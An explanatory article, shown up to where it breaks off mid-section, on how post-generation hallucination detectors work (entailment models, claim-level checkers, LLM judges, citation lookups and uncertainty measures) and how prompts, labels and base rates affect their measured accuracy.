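# Detecting hallucinations after generation: how well detectors work and how much the prompt matters

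## What is a post-generation hallucination detector, and where does a prompt enter it?

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. The text is usually fluent, but it can contain a court case that never happened, a wrong date, or a claim that appears nowhere in the document the model was supposed to summarise. Researchers call such content a hallucination. A post-generation hallucination detector estimates whether an answer that a model has already written contains hallucinations. A chatbot's operator might use that estimate to withhold the answer or send it to a human reviewer.

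The generator is the model that wrote the answer. Many detectors are also language models, or use numbers taken from one, so someone must choose what text to give them and how to format it. Both that text and the prompt given to the generator could affect how well detection works.

### Hallucination, faithfulness and factual correctness

In the broad sense, a hallucination is content in an answer that is fabricated, false, or unsupported by the source it should be based on. This definition combines two tests, faithfulness and factual correctness. An answer is faithful if a given source or reference text supports everything in it, and factually correct if its claims are true, whether or not a given reference mentions them.

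Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, describe an example where the tests give different results. Asked what color the sky is on a clear day, a model replies, "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean." The reference answer is "Blue". A strict faithfulness test marks the reply as hallucinated because the reference doesn't mention cerulean. The researchers count the shade as a true detail, so a factual-correctness test accepts the reply.

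They also write the two tests as formulas, with R as the reference and the answer split into individual claims. Under faithfulness, the answer is labeled 1 (hallucinated) if R fails to support at least one claim. Under factual correctness, it is labeled 1 only if R contradicts at least one claim, or if at least one specific, checkable claim (a date, a name, a number) is false. Failing to support a claim is a much weaker condition than contradicting it, so the tests disagree over claims that R neither supports nor contradicts.

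The labels are the same for many answers. If the question is the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", then "Lyon" fails both tests. "Paris, founded in 1887" also fails both, because the date is false even though the core answer is correct. "I am not sure" is unhelpful, but it passes the factual test because it asserts nothing false.

The right test depends on the task. When a model summarises a report, or answers from documents that a search step has fetched (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), the user wants claims supported by the source, so even a true addition from elsewhere is a fault. When a trivia answer is checked against a one-word key, the same strictness penalises a reply for including more than the key.

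*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as output inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. It calls a conflict with the input intrinsic and a conflict with the training data extrinsic. It treats "factuality", meaning correctness against an outside authority, as a separate matter. In the paper's example, a model whose training data end in 2023 is asked in 2025 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics. If it answers Tokyo, the answer is false but not a hallucination by this definition, because it is consistent with the training data.

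The split is reasonable because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while giving it documents adds knowledge. But the definition is hard to apply because few people can search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it.

Much of the detection literature still uses the older definition of hallucination, which includes factual errors. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis) covers 50 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025, of which 37 target factual errors, 12 target faithfulness and one targets both. The review excludes methods that receive a source document as part of the input, so we can infer little from these counts about RAG or summarisation.

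### What goes in and what comes out

A detector receives at least a question and an answer. Some detectors also receive a source, such as a retrieved passage. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, defines a detector as a function G of a question Q and an answer A. G(Q, A) equals 0 if the answer agrees in meaning with a truthful response, and 1 otherwise.

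Most detectors produce a score that rises with the estimated risk of hallucination, and the user picks a threshold above which an answer is flagged. Others return a label directly. One judge (a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is hallucinated) in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) returns a probability between 0 and 1, with a confidence value and its reasoning. A judge in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) returns only True or False.

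A detector's verdict can apply to a whole response, a sentence, a single claim, or a span of a few tokens. If the response is "Paris, founded in 1887, is the capital of France", a response-level detector should flag the whole response, a claim-level detector should pass the claim about the capital and flag the founding date, and a span-level detector should mark only the year. Finer verdicts are easy to convert into a response-level verdict, since one false claim is enough to flag the response. A response-level verdict doesn't identify which claim or span is wrong, so finding the error requires more work.

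The unit also changes every rate a study reports, because the share of claims that are hallucinated differs from the share of responses that contain a hallucination. If 30% of claims were hallucinated and errors were independent, a response with five claims would have an 83% chance of containing at least one. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower.

Benchmarks also include a reference answer, which many detectors never see. A person or a program compares each generated answer with the reference and records the label that the detector should have produced, which is then used to grade the detector. Very often that program is itself a judge, so the same sort of prompted language model serves both as a detector and as the source of the labels used to grade detectors. A badly worded prompt leads to wrong verdicts when the model is the detector, and to wrong labels when it is the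 grader, which make good detectors look bad or bad ones look good.

### Three levels of access

What a detector can use depends on how much of the generator its operator can see. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels.

A detector with black-box access has only the text of the answer and perhaps of other answers to the same question. It can pass the text to a judge, look up the claims, or test whether the answers agree.

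With gray-box access, the detector can also use the probability that the generator gave to each token. A run of improbable tokens may be a warning sign. Li and colleagues also classify semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among several sampled answers, as gray-box because their version weights the samples by probability.

A detector with white-box access can use the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. A common approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns in those numbers go with false answers.

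Companies that sell access to a model over the internet rarely expose its hidden states, and many restrict token probabilities. That probably explains why Bestetti and colleagues found 34 text-only methods and 16 that need the model's internals. (They count token probabilities as internals, so their "white-box" category includes methods that use either probabilities or hidden states.) Someone without this access can still run the finished text through a different, open model and use that model's probabilities or hidden states. These describe how the second model processes the answer, which may not match what happened in the generator.

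### The three places where a prompt enters

**The generation prompt** is the full input given to the generator to produce the answer, and it nearly always contains more than the question. Valjakka and colleagues gave each model the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." followed by a question such as the one about the sky. Software wrapped both in the model's chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start. Other studies add worked examples or extra demands. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, adds an instruction to cite sources inline to every question. Changing the generation prompt can change the answer that the detector has to assess.

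**The detector prompt** is the set of instructions that a judge receives. The one in *FlashAttention with Statistics* has slots for the question, the reference evidence and the candidate answer. It defines a hallucinated answer and ends with "Is the candidate answer hallucinated?" The judge in *From Tokens to Semantics* gets no evidence. Its instructions are to rely on its own knowledge and look for signs such as suspiciously specific details or internal inconsistency.

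Small differences in a prompt's wording can change what counts as a hallucination. One prompt that Valjakka and colleagues tried defines a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer". Under another, correct details missing from the reference do not count. A judge that follows the first prompt must flag the cerulean answer, while a judge that follows the second must pass it.

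**The scoring template** is the text layout in which a finished answer goes back through a model so that the detector can read probabilities or hidden states. Nobody has to ask for an opinion. A minimal template would be a single line:

> Question: What color is the sky on a clear day? Answer: Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean.

Another researcher might leave out the question, or put the same words inside chat markers. This looks like housekeeping, but a language model's numbers depend on everything that comes before each token. The probability of an answer with tokens a₁, a₂, … given a preceding text Q is a product:

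P(answer | Q) = P(a₁ | Q) × P(a₂ | Q, a₁) × P(a₃ | Q, a₁, a₂) × …

Q includes the template, so changing the layout can change every factor in the product, and the hidden states too, even when the answer stays the same. Li and colleagues, for instance, average the hidden states over the answer's tokens by default. The average excludes template tokens that come before the answer, but those tokens still affect every hidden state in it.

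These categories overlap in two cases. In self-evaluation, a model is asked whether its own answer is true or false, and the detector reads the probability of the word "False". The text of that request is both a detector prompt and a scoring template. Other detectors record the probabilities or hidden states while the generator is writing, so they need no separate template because the generation prompt is already the preceding text. For these detectors, a new generation prompt can change both the answer and the measurement. If detection accuracy drops after the generation prompt changes, the cause could be answers that are harder to classify, a disturbed signal, or both. Separating these causes requires an experiment that holds the answers fixed.

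### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector gives two hallucinated answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.45 it flags two answers, one of them rightly. The standard measures are then:

- Recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags: 1 of 2, or 50%.
- Precision, the share of flags that are right: 1 of 2, or 50%.
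- False-positive rate, the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags: 1 of 3, or 33%.

Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also catches the second hallucination. Recall rises to 100% and precision to 67%, while the false-positive rate does not change. Usually, though, a lower threshold raises recall but also causes more false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm a missed hallucination does compared with an unnecessary check.

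AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. The toy data contain six pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, and the hallucinated answer scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Li and colleagues use AUROC as their main measure, which makes sense for comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales.

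AUROC does not account for the base rate, which is the share of answers that contain a hallucination. If 100 of 1,000 answers contain one, a detector with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate flags 80 of those 100 answers and 180 of the 900 good ones. Only 80 of its 260 flags are correct, a precision of 31%, even though its recall and false-positive rate both sound respectable.

In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f:

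precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The same detector's precision rises to 77% when the base rate is 45%, even though the detector itself has not improved. At a 10% base rate, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 9% for half its flags to be correct. This difference matters because research datasets often contain far more errors than a deployed system might produce. Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 answers from three small models by hand and found that between 38% and 51% were hallucinated, depending on the model. They warn against reading those shares as estimates of how common hallucination is in general.

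The 740 unflagged answers in the example still include 20 hallucinations. Anyone who reads only those answers sees a hallucination rate of 2.7% instead of 10%, but misses the 180 good answers that the detector flagged.

Cohen's kappa measures how well two labellers, whether people or programs, agree after subtracting chance agreement. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

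Kappa's correction for chance agreement can be large. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, two people labelled the same 300 answers and agreed on 271 of them, or 90.3%. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about half, and kappa was 0.808, which is strong. A labeller who marks every answer as correct in a set where 10% are hallucinated also agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but has a kappa of 0.

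### How often models hallucinate

Much depends on the base rate, which has no single value. HalluHard, published in February 2026, measures it with a demanding test. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model, playing the user, added two follow-up questions to each conversation, and the generator had to support its factual claims with citations.

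Outside programming, a judge then extracted individual claims, searched the web, and opened the full cited sources, including PDFs. A claim counted as hallucinated if the cited source did not exist, was wrongly described, or did not support the claim. This tests faithfulness to the cited source, so a true statement with a made-up citation fails. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages, imports and function calls, and a single one was enough to count the whole response as hallucinated.

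The best configuration, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking was 38.2% with search and 53.8% without.

Search helped much more with finding real sources than with representing them accurately. On research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the source it cited. These figures come from an automated judge, which matched the human consensus 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content in a check of more than 120 claims.

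Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions for HalluHard. They note that GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, an older benchmark about well-documented topics, even without web search. If a claim-level detector had the 80% recall and 20% false-positive rate from the example on both benchmarks, about 63% of its flags would be correct at HalluHard's 30% hallucination rate, compared with about 4% at LongFact's 1%.

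Figures for models released since then measure different things. The Decoder reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Of the questions a model did not get right, this rate is the share it answered wrongly when it could have declined. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, so it gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions.

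*HalluWorld* (2026) compares a model's statements with a controlled reference world. On its hardest subset, GPT-5.5 scored 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17.8% to 19.5%, depending on the setting (lower is better). OpenAI's older o3 did slightly better, at 15.5%.

How refusals are counted can by itself change how large the gap between two models looks. In Bang and colleagues' tests of 2024 models, Llama-3.1-405B was wrong on 27% of the short factual questions it attempted and GPT-4o on 45%. But the Llama model declined more than half of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so they were wrong on about 12% and 43% of all questions, respectively.

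Public evidence on the newest models mostly shows the direction of change in hallucination rates. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a French technology article, reports a significant reduction in that model's hallucinations. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Sol makes about half as many factual mistakes as its predecessor. If that holds in ordinary use, users will benefit, but detectors will become less precise. In the 1,000-answer example, halving the base rate from 10% to 5% without changing the detector lowers its precision from 31% to 17%.

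## How do detectors check an answer against evidence or a judge's knowledge?

A detector that works from text alone needs something to compare the answer with. An entailment model compares the answer with a source document. A claim-level checker searches for evidence on each claim. A judge may receive a source or rely on what it learned in training. An existence check looks up a cited case or paper in a database.

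An invented example shows how the first three work. A user asks who Marie Curie was, and a model replies:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1908.

The birthplace and the physics prize are correct, but Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911. Suppose that the detector also has this source:

> Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and received the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

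The scores and verdicts given below for this answer are illustrative.

### Entailment models

An entailment model estimates whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. Researchers also call this task natural language inference, or NLI. To check the Curie answer, the detector supplies the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. The model returns three probabilities that add up to 1:

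- Entailment (the source supports the answer): 0.03
- Neutral (the source neither supports nor contradicts it): 0.05
- Contradiction (the source conflicts with it): 0.92

The detector then flags the answer if the entailment probability is below a threshold. Here the probability is 0.03, so the detector flags the answer at a threshold of 0.5. To rank answers by risk, it can use 1 minus the entailment probability, which is 0.97 for this answer.

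One wrong year made the whole answer fail. Running the model on each sentence separately helps locate the error. The first sentence might score 0.98 for entailment and the second, about the prizes, 0.02, so the error must be in the second. GraphEval, one of the methods that Bestetti and colleagues reviewed, narrows the search further by splitting the answer into triples of subject, relation and object. It tests each triple against the source with an entailment model and returns the ones that fail. For the Curie answer, it would ideally return only the triple that links the chemistry prize to 1908.

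Missing evidence is harder to deal with. If the source left out Curie's birthplace, the first sentence might score 0.04 for entailment, 0.94 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. A detector that flags sentences with low entailment scores would flag this one, which is correct when checking faithfulness to the source but wrong when checking factual correctness, because the sentence is true.

A developer who cares about factual correctness could instead flag only sentences with a high contradiction probability. The Warsaw sentence would then pass, but so would "Marie Curie was born in Kraków", because a source that doesn't mention her birthplace contradicts neither. Changing the threshold can't reliably separate the two sentences, so the detector needs a source that states where she was born.

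An entailment model also can't detect errors in its source. If the source gave 1908 for the chemistry prize, the false claim would get a high entailment score and pass. In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks and detectors define hallucination, Belikova and Rykov (2026) likewise point out that content can be fully supported by its context and still conflict with the facts.

Splitting a long document into passages and testing the answer against each one can separate facts that belong together. If Curie's chemistry prize appears in one passage and the year she received it in another, neither passage alone entails a correct sentence containing both.

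### Claim-level checkers

A claim-level checker splits the answer into claims before looking for evidence. FActScore, introduced in 2023, is the best-known early example. It breaks a long text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and labels each fact as supported or unsupported by a knowledge source. The score is the share of facts that are supported.

A checker of this kind would handle the Curie answer as follows.

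| Claim after splitting | Evidence retrieved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | "Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867" | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | "shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics" | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1908. | "received the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" | Contradicted |

The last step combines the verdicts. Two of the three claims have support, so the FActScore is 2/3, or 0.67. An operator who wants a yes-or-no label could flag any answer with at least one unsupported claim, including this one. The verdicts also show which year to check, unlike the entailment scores for the whole answer.

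The splitter has replaced "She won" in the answer with "Marie Curie won" in the claims. Without that replacement, a search for the claim might retrieve evidence about another laureate. Splitters therefore have to fill in names, places and dates that are given only in the surrounding text. Many also drop statements that nobody can verify, such as "Curie was an inspiration to us all".

A splitter can also remove the error. If it shortens the last claim to "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", the wrong year disappears and the evidence supports the claim. Splitting too finely can also hide an error. For example, a careless splitter might divide the false sentence "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1903 and the physics prize in 1911" into four claims: she won a chemistry prize, she won a physics prize, she won a prize in 1903, and she won a prize in 1911. All four are true, although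 the original sentence swapped the dates.

The splitter affects the score even when every verdict is right. Suppose it also extracts "Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics", "Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Curie won two Nobel Prizes". Now five of six claims have support, and the score for the same answer rises from 0.67 to 0.83. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat splitting as part of the detector and warn that claim-level scores can mix up the quality of the splitting with the quality of the checking. To compare two checkers, they suggest first converting the claim verdicts into sentence verdicts, which makes the units equal but loses some detail about where the error is.

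Belikova and Rykov distinguish claims that the retrieved evidence supports, contradicts or leaves undetermined. FActScore combines the last two under one label, so a true claim about an obscure person can receive the same label as a claim that the evidence refutes. FactCheckBench, a later benchmark, has separate labels for complete support, partial support, refutation and irrelevant evidence, so a reviewer can see whether to correct a claim or keep searching.

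The choice of evidence can matter as much as the amount. *Facts&Evidence* (2025) describes an interactive tool that checks machine-written text claim by claim against web sources. It labels each piece of evidence by source type, and the user can exclude types that seem unreliable. A claim that passes with blogs included could therefore fail without them. On a dataset called FAVA, the paper reports a gain of 40 points over earlier systems in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

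Newer systems put more effort into finding evidence against a claim. RealTiCheck, a tool from the University of California San Diego, checks news claims people have selected, so it doesn't need to split a model's answer. Homeland Security News Wire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers* describes the process. A language model searches only the last 24 hours of coverage from news outlets the user has chosen. It poses five questions that challenge the claim, and the tool retrieves the top ten results for each. The tool then splits those results into smaller pieces, examines each one for evidence, and uses machine learning to combine the findings into a verdict.

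The researchers found that these challenging questions worked better than a less adversarial approach. They ran the tool on 174 recent claims and had seven professional fact-checkers review its verdicts. Each verdict reports whether the chosen outlets contain evidence for the claim. "We are not saying that the claims are true or false," says Deepak Kumar, the senior author. If all the outlets repeat the same mistake, the tool will report support for it.

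Longer answers are more likely to trigger false alarms because each extra claim is another chance for error. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims and its errors are independent. An answer with 20 correct claims then has a 64% chance of receiving at least one false flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). An operator who withholds every flagged answer would therefore withhold most fully correct answers of this length. Requiring two flags would reduce these false alarms, but it would also let through more answers with only one false claim.

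### Judges

A judge can do the whole check in one step, with or without a source. Bestetti and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found that 17 used a judge as the main technique or an important part of it. Six of those gave the judge outside evidence, and the other eleven relied on the model's own knowledge or behaviour.

*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, includes a typical prompt for a judge that is given evidence. The prompt supplies text from the reviewed paper and one sentence from the review. It defines a hallucinated claim as one the paper does not support or that is incorrect relative to the paper. The judge must ignore tone and opinion, so a complaint that a paper lacks novelty doesn't count as a hallucination. The judge must return a single field, "hallucination", set to true or false.

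With the Curie source as evidence, a judge of this kind would return false for the first sentence and true for the second. Like the entailment model, it would flag the sentence containing the error without identifying the wrong prize. The operator could also ask for a reason, which might be that the source gives 1911 for the chemistry prize. That explanation would be useful, but a language model also generated it, so a reviewer should check it against the source.

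A judge can apply instructions that an entailment model cannot take as input. *HalluPeer*'s exception for opinions is one example, and a developer can add it without training a new model. The drawback is that the verdict then depends on the wording, as the cerulean example showed.

Without a source, the judge has only the question, the answer and what it learned in training. It might return "true" for the Curie answer, with a probability of 0.9 and the comment that she won the chemistry prize in 1911. That date appears in many texts, so a capable model has probably learned it. If the question is about an obscure chemist, the judge may have learned nothing useful and would have to rely on signs such as suspicious precision. It could then rate a true but very specific date as less likely to be correct than a vague false claim.

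The judge may also have learned the same error as the generator. If both models learned from texts that give the wrong year, 1908, the generator writes 1908 and the judge approves it. Bestetti and colleagues warn that a judge with the same biases as the model it checks can pass a hallucinated claim. They also describe the opposite failure, in which the judge itself hallucinates and rejects a correct statement.

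Several studies in the review use more than one judge and take a majority vote. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of hallucinations and their misses are independent, the majority misses about 10%. If all three learned the same false claims and miss the same answers, the majority still misses 20%, and the unanimous votes make these errors look more trustworthy.

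Giving the judge a source addresses this problem more directly. A judge that has learned 1908 can still find "1911" in the Curie source and flag the answer. It could also misread the source or follow its training instead. Its verdict now depends on the quality of the source, as an entailment model's does.

Judges can also pass their mistakes on to other detectors. Three of the reviewed studies used a strong language model to label examples and then trained a smaller model on those labels. The smaller model takes less compute to run, but it also learns from the strong model's wrong labels.

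Detectors often combine these mechanisms. A claim-level checker can use an entailment model or a judge to compare each claim with its evidence. Replacing that component can change the verdicts even if the claims and evidence stay the same.

### Looking up citations

Citations are easier to check than most claims because databases list cases and papers in a standard form. They also need checking. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database that lists more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material. *Legal Hallucination*, a benchmark from Princeton researchers, found that newer GPT models did not consistently invent fewer legal citations than older ones.

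An existence check first extracts each citation from the text and splits it into fields. For a paper, these are the title, authors, venue, year and often a DOI (a permanent identifier). The check then searches a database for the title or DOI and compares any record it finds with the citation. If nothing matches, it flags the citation as possibly invented.

Authors shorten titles and software garbles accents, so checkers use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are instead of requiring them to be identical. A checker may reject a real paper cited without its subtitle if the similarity threshold is strict, or accept an invented title that resembles a real one if the threshold is loose.

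Checking titles alone finds many fabricated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) searched papers from computational linguistics conferences and found hallucinated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Some references were flagged wrongly because the software parsed the citation badly or matched too strictly. These errors rarely occurred in a row, so several consecutive flagged references are better evidence of fabrication than one.

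But a title match does not prove that the rest of the citation is real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue, but with entirely wrong authors and a page number that didn't match the start of any paper in those proceedings. Another reference had the right title and DOI but listed three prominent researchers who had not written the paper. A checker has to compare the author field to catch that error. The study confirmed 30 hallucinated references among 464 candidates, using a conservative manual check that probably left out some doubtful cases.

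*Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested a tool that compares several fields of a citation with records in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. Given 100 fabricated citations, the tool classed 66 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial matches, and it missed six. Its recall was 94% if a partial match counts as a flag and 66% if it doesn't. Because all 100 citations were fabricated, these results don't show how often the tool would flag a genuine one.

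An earlier manual analysis of the same 100 citations helps explain the partial matches. It classed 66% as total fabrications and 27% as real references with some details changed. These proportions are close to the tool's, but the tool's developers don't claim that the two methods classed each citation the same way. The manual analysis also found several kinds of error in every citation, and the developers link the tool's six misses to such combinations.

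A much larger audit by a Columbia University team measured precision by checking 21.6 million references with DOIs in 500,000 science and engineering papers. According to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), the team's software classified 1,135 references as fabricated because it could not find their titles in online databases. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated.

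That precision is impressive at such a low base rate, with only about one reference in 19,000 flagged. If 14.2% of the flags were wrong, the software falsely flagged about 161 references, or seven or eight per million. A detector with even a 1% false-positive rate would have flagged more than 200,000 genuine references. The audit does not show how many fabricated references the software missed, and it excluded every reference without a DOI.

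The base rate of fabrication is much higher in a chatbot's reference list. The same team reported in a preprint that 26 language models fabricated 55% of the medical references they had to supply. At that rate, most flags from even a much cruder checker would be correct.

Existence checks can also lack evidence, because a database may not include a new preprint, an old book or an unpublished court decision. A failed search is therefore a reason to look elsewhere, and an operator who treats it as proof of fabrication will wrongly accuse some careful writers.

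### Real citations that do not support the claim

An existence check passes any citation whose record is correct, even if the cited work contradicts the claim. Suppose the Curie answer cited a real biography for the 1908 prize, but the biography gives the year as 1911. The citation would pass because the biography is in the database, and a reader would have to open the book to find the error.

An order denying a new trial in a Georgia murder case contained both kinds of error. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) reports that the state's chief justice told a prosecutor the order had at least five citations to cases that do not exist. He said it also had at least five more to cases that do not support the point in question, including three quotations that do not exist. A database lookup could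 catch the nonexistent cases, and a text search of the cited opinions could catch the false quotations. For the remaining citations, someone has to compare the legal point with what the court decided.

Unsupported claims with real citations may be a larger problem than invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of non-existent references in research papers, describes them as more prevalent and harder to detect. On HalluHard's research questions, 29.5% of claims from Claude Opus 4.5 with web search lacked support, but only 7% had bad references, so checking only whether the references exist would have missed unsupported claims making up at least 22% of all claims.

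Catching these errors takes more steps. The checker has to find the cited work, get its full text, locate the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, again by entailment or judging. A paywall can block access to the full text, and a short abstract may neither support nor contradict a detailed claim.

Georgia Tech's Mellea Legal Requirements Checker extracts the case citations from a legal document, then checks whether each one is authentic and supports the document's content, according to the university's October 30 announcement, *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Two master's students, Adrian Lozada and Di Wu, built the tool on Mellea, an open-source framework from IBM.

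Mellea is a framework meant to make a language model's output more predictable. The developer writes rules for the output in ordinary code, and Mellea calls the model again until the output satisfies them. Code can easily enforce a rule that every citation must receive a verdict in the right format, but a judge model could still return "supported" for a case that contradicts the argument. Code can't catch that error as easily, because whether a case supports a legal argument is a matter of interpretation.

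The team tested the tool on 26 public court filings that contained falsified citations. It can process a document in about eight minutes. The announcement describes the tool as accurate but gives no recall, precision or false-positive rate. The team has also released a test dataset, which other researchers could use to measure those rates. They would need to measure invented cases separately from real cases that don't support the argument, because a tool could find nearly all the invented cases and still miss most of the misused real ones.

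## How do detectors read the model's own uncertainty?

A detector can also work without a source or a judge's knowledge, by estimating how certain the generator was. These methods assume that a model is less certain when it makes something up than when it has learned the fact, and that its answers therefore vary more from one attempt to the next.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates a model's uncertainty with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability because Messi appears often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely. The model still has to produce one of them, and the sentence will read as fluently as the one about Messi.

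Asking again can then produce a different profession, because chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might correctly answer KRAS G12C on one attempt and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on the next. The paper separates these errors from ones a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data repeated a misconception. The assumption that a model is uncertain when it is wrong fits confabulations well,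 but it gives no reason to expect uncertainty when an error is consistent.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask. An operator adds an instruction such as "State how likely your answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100" and turns the reply c into a risk score:

risk = 1 − c/100

If a model answers that Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1908 and states 90% confidence, the detector subtracts that confidence from 1 to get a risk score of 0.10. This method needs only the model's text output, so it works with any chatbot.

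A model's stated confidence is itself generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Ranking answers by risk doesn't require calibration, only that wrong answers get lower confidence than correct ones. A model that states 95% for every correct answer and 90% for every wrong one is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1. If it stated 95% for every answer, its AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance. Li and colleagues found that the usefulness of stated confidence varied strongly between tasks and models.

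Self-evaluation uses the probability the model gives to the word "False", which is a finer score than a round percentage. Farquhar and colleagues tested a more elaborate version called P(True). The model first generates several answers to the question. It then gets a new prompt that lists them and repeats the main answer, and it judges whether the main answer is true or false. The prompt also contains up to 20 worked examples with known verdicts, so this version needs some labelled data.

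These methods only work if the model is fairly capable. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) collected 245 statements written by OPT-6.7b, a small open model from Meta. When the same model was given a few examples and asked to classify the statements as true or false, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4 classified 84.4% correctly.

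### Perplexity and length-normalised entropy

Token probabilities measure uncertainty without asking for an opinion. For an answer with T tokens, the usual score is the average negative logarithm of their probabilities:

score = −(1/T) × [ln P(a₁ | Q) + ln P(a₂ | Q, a₁) + … ]

*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the average negative log probability of an answer's tokens its perplexity. Strictly, perplexity is the exponential of this average, but the two rank answers identically. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the score is (0.11 + 0.22 + 1.20)/3, or 0.51. Raising the last probability to 0.95 lowers the score to 0.13.

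Dividing by T keeps long answers from scoring as riskier merely because they contain more tokens, but it also dilutes the effect of a single doubtful token. Suppose an answer has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each and one token, a year, with a probability of 0.1. Its score is 0.16, about the same as that of an answer in which every token has a probability of 0.85. Manakul and colleagues therefore also tried using the score of the least probable token alone, which would be 2.30 here.

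Neither version separates doubt about a fact from doubt about wording. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave the false sentence "Kevin Durant is a baseball player" about three billion times the probability of "Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player", which is true but misspelled. A detector can therefore flag a correct answer because it contains an unusual name or odd phrasing, and can miss a popular falsehood.

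Length-normalised entropy takes the average over several answers. The generator answers the same question K times, the detector computes the score above for each answer, and the result is the mean:

LN-entropy = (1/K) × (score₁ + score₂ + … + score_K)

Chen and colleagues used ten answers. Averaging over several answers makes the result depend less on any one of them and captures the generator's uncertainty about the question as a whole. Differences in wording are still a problem, because the probability of a single meaning is split among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

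### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT checks for disagreement between answers and needs no probabilities. Manakul and colleagues generated a main answer at temperature 0 and 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, then compared each sentence of the main answer with each of the others.

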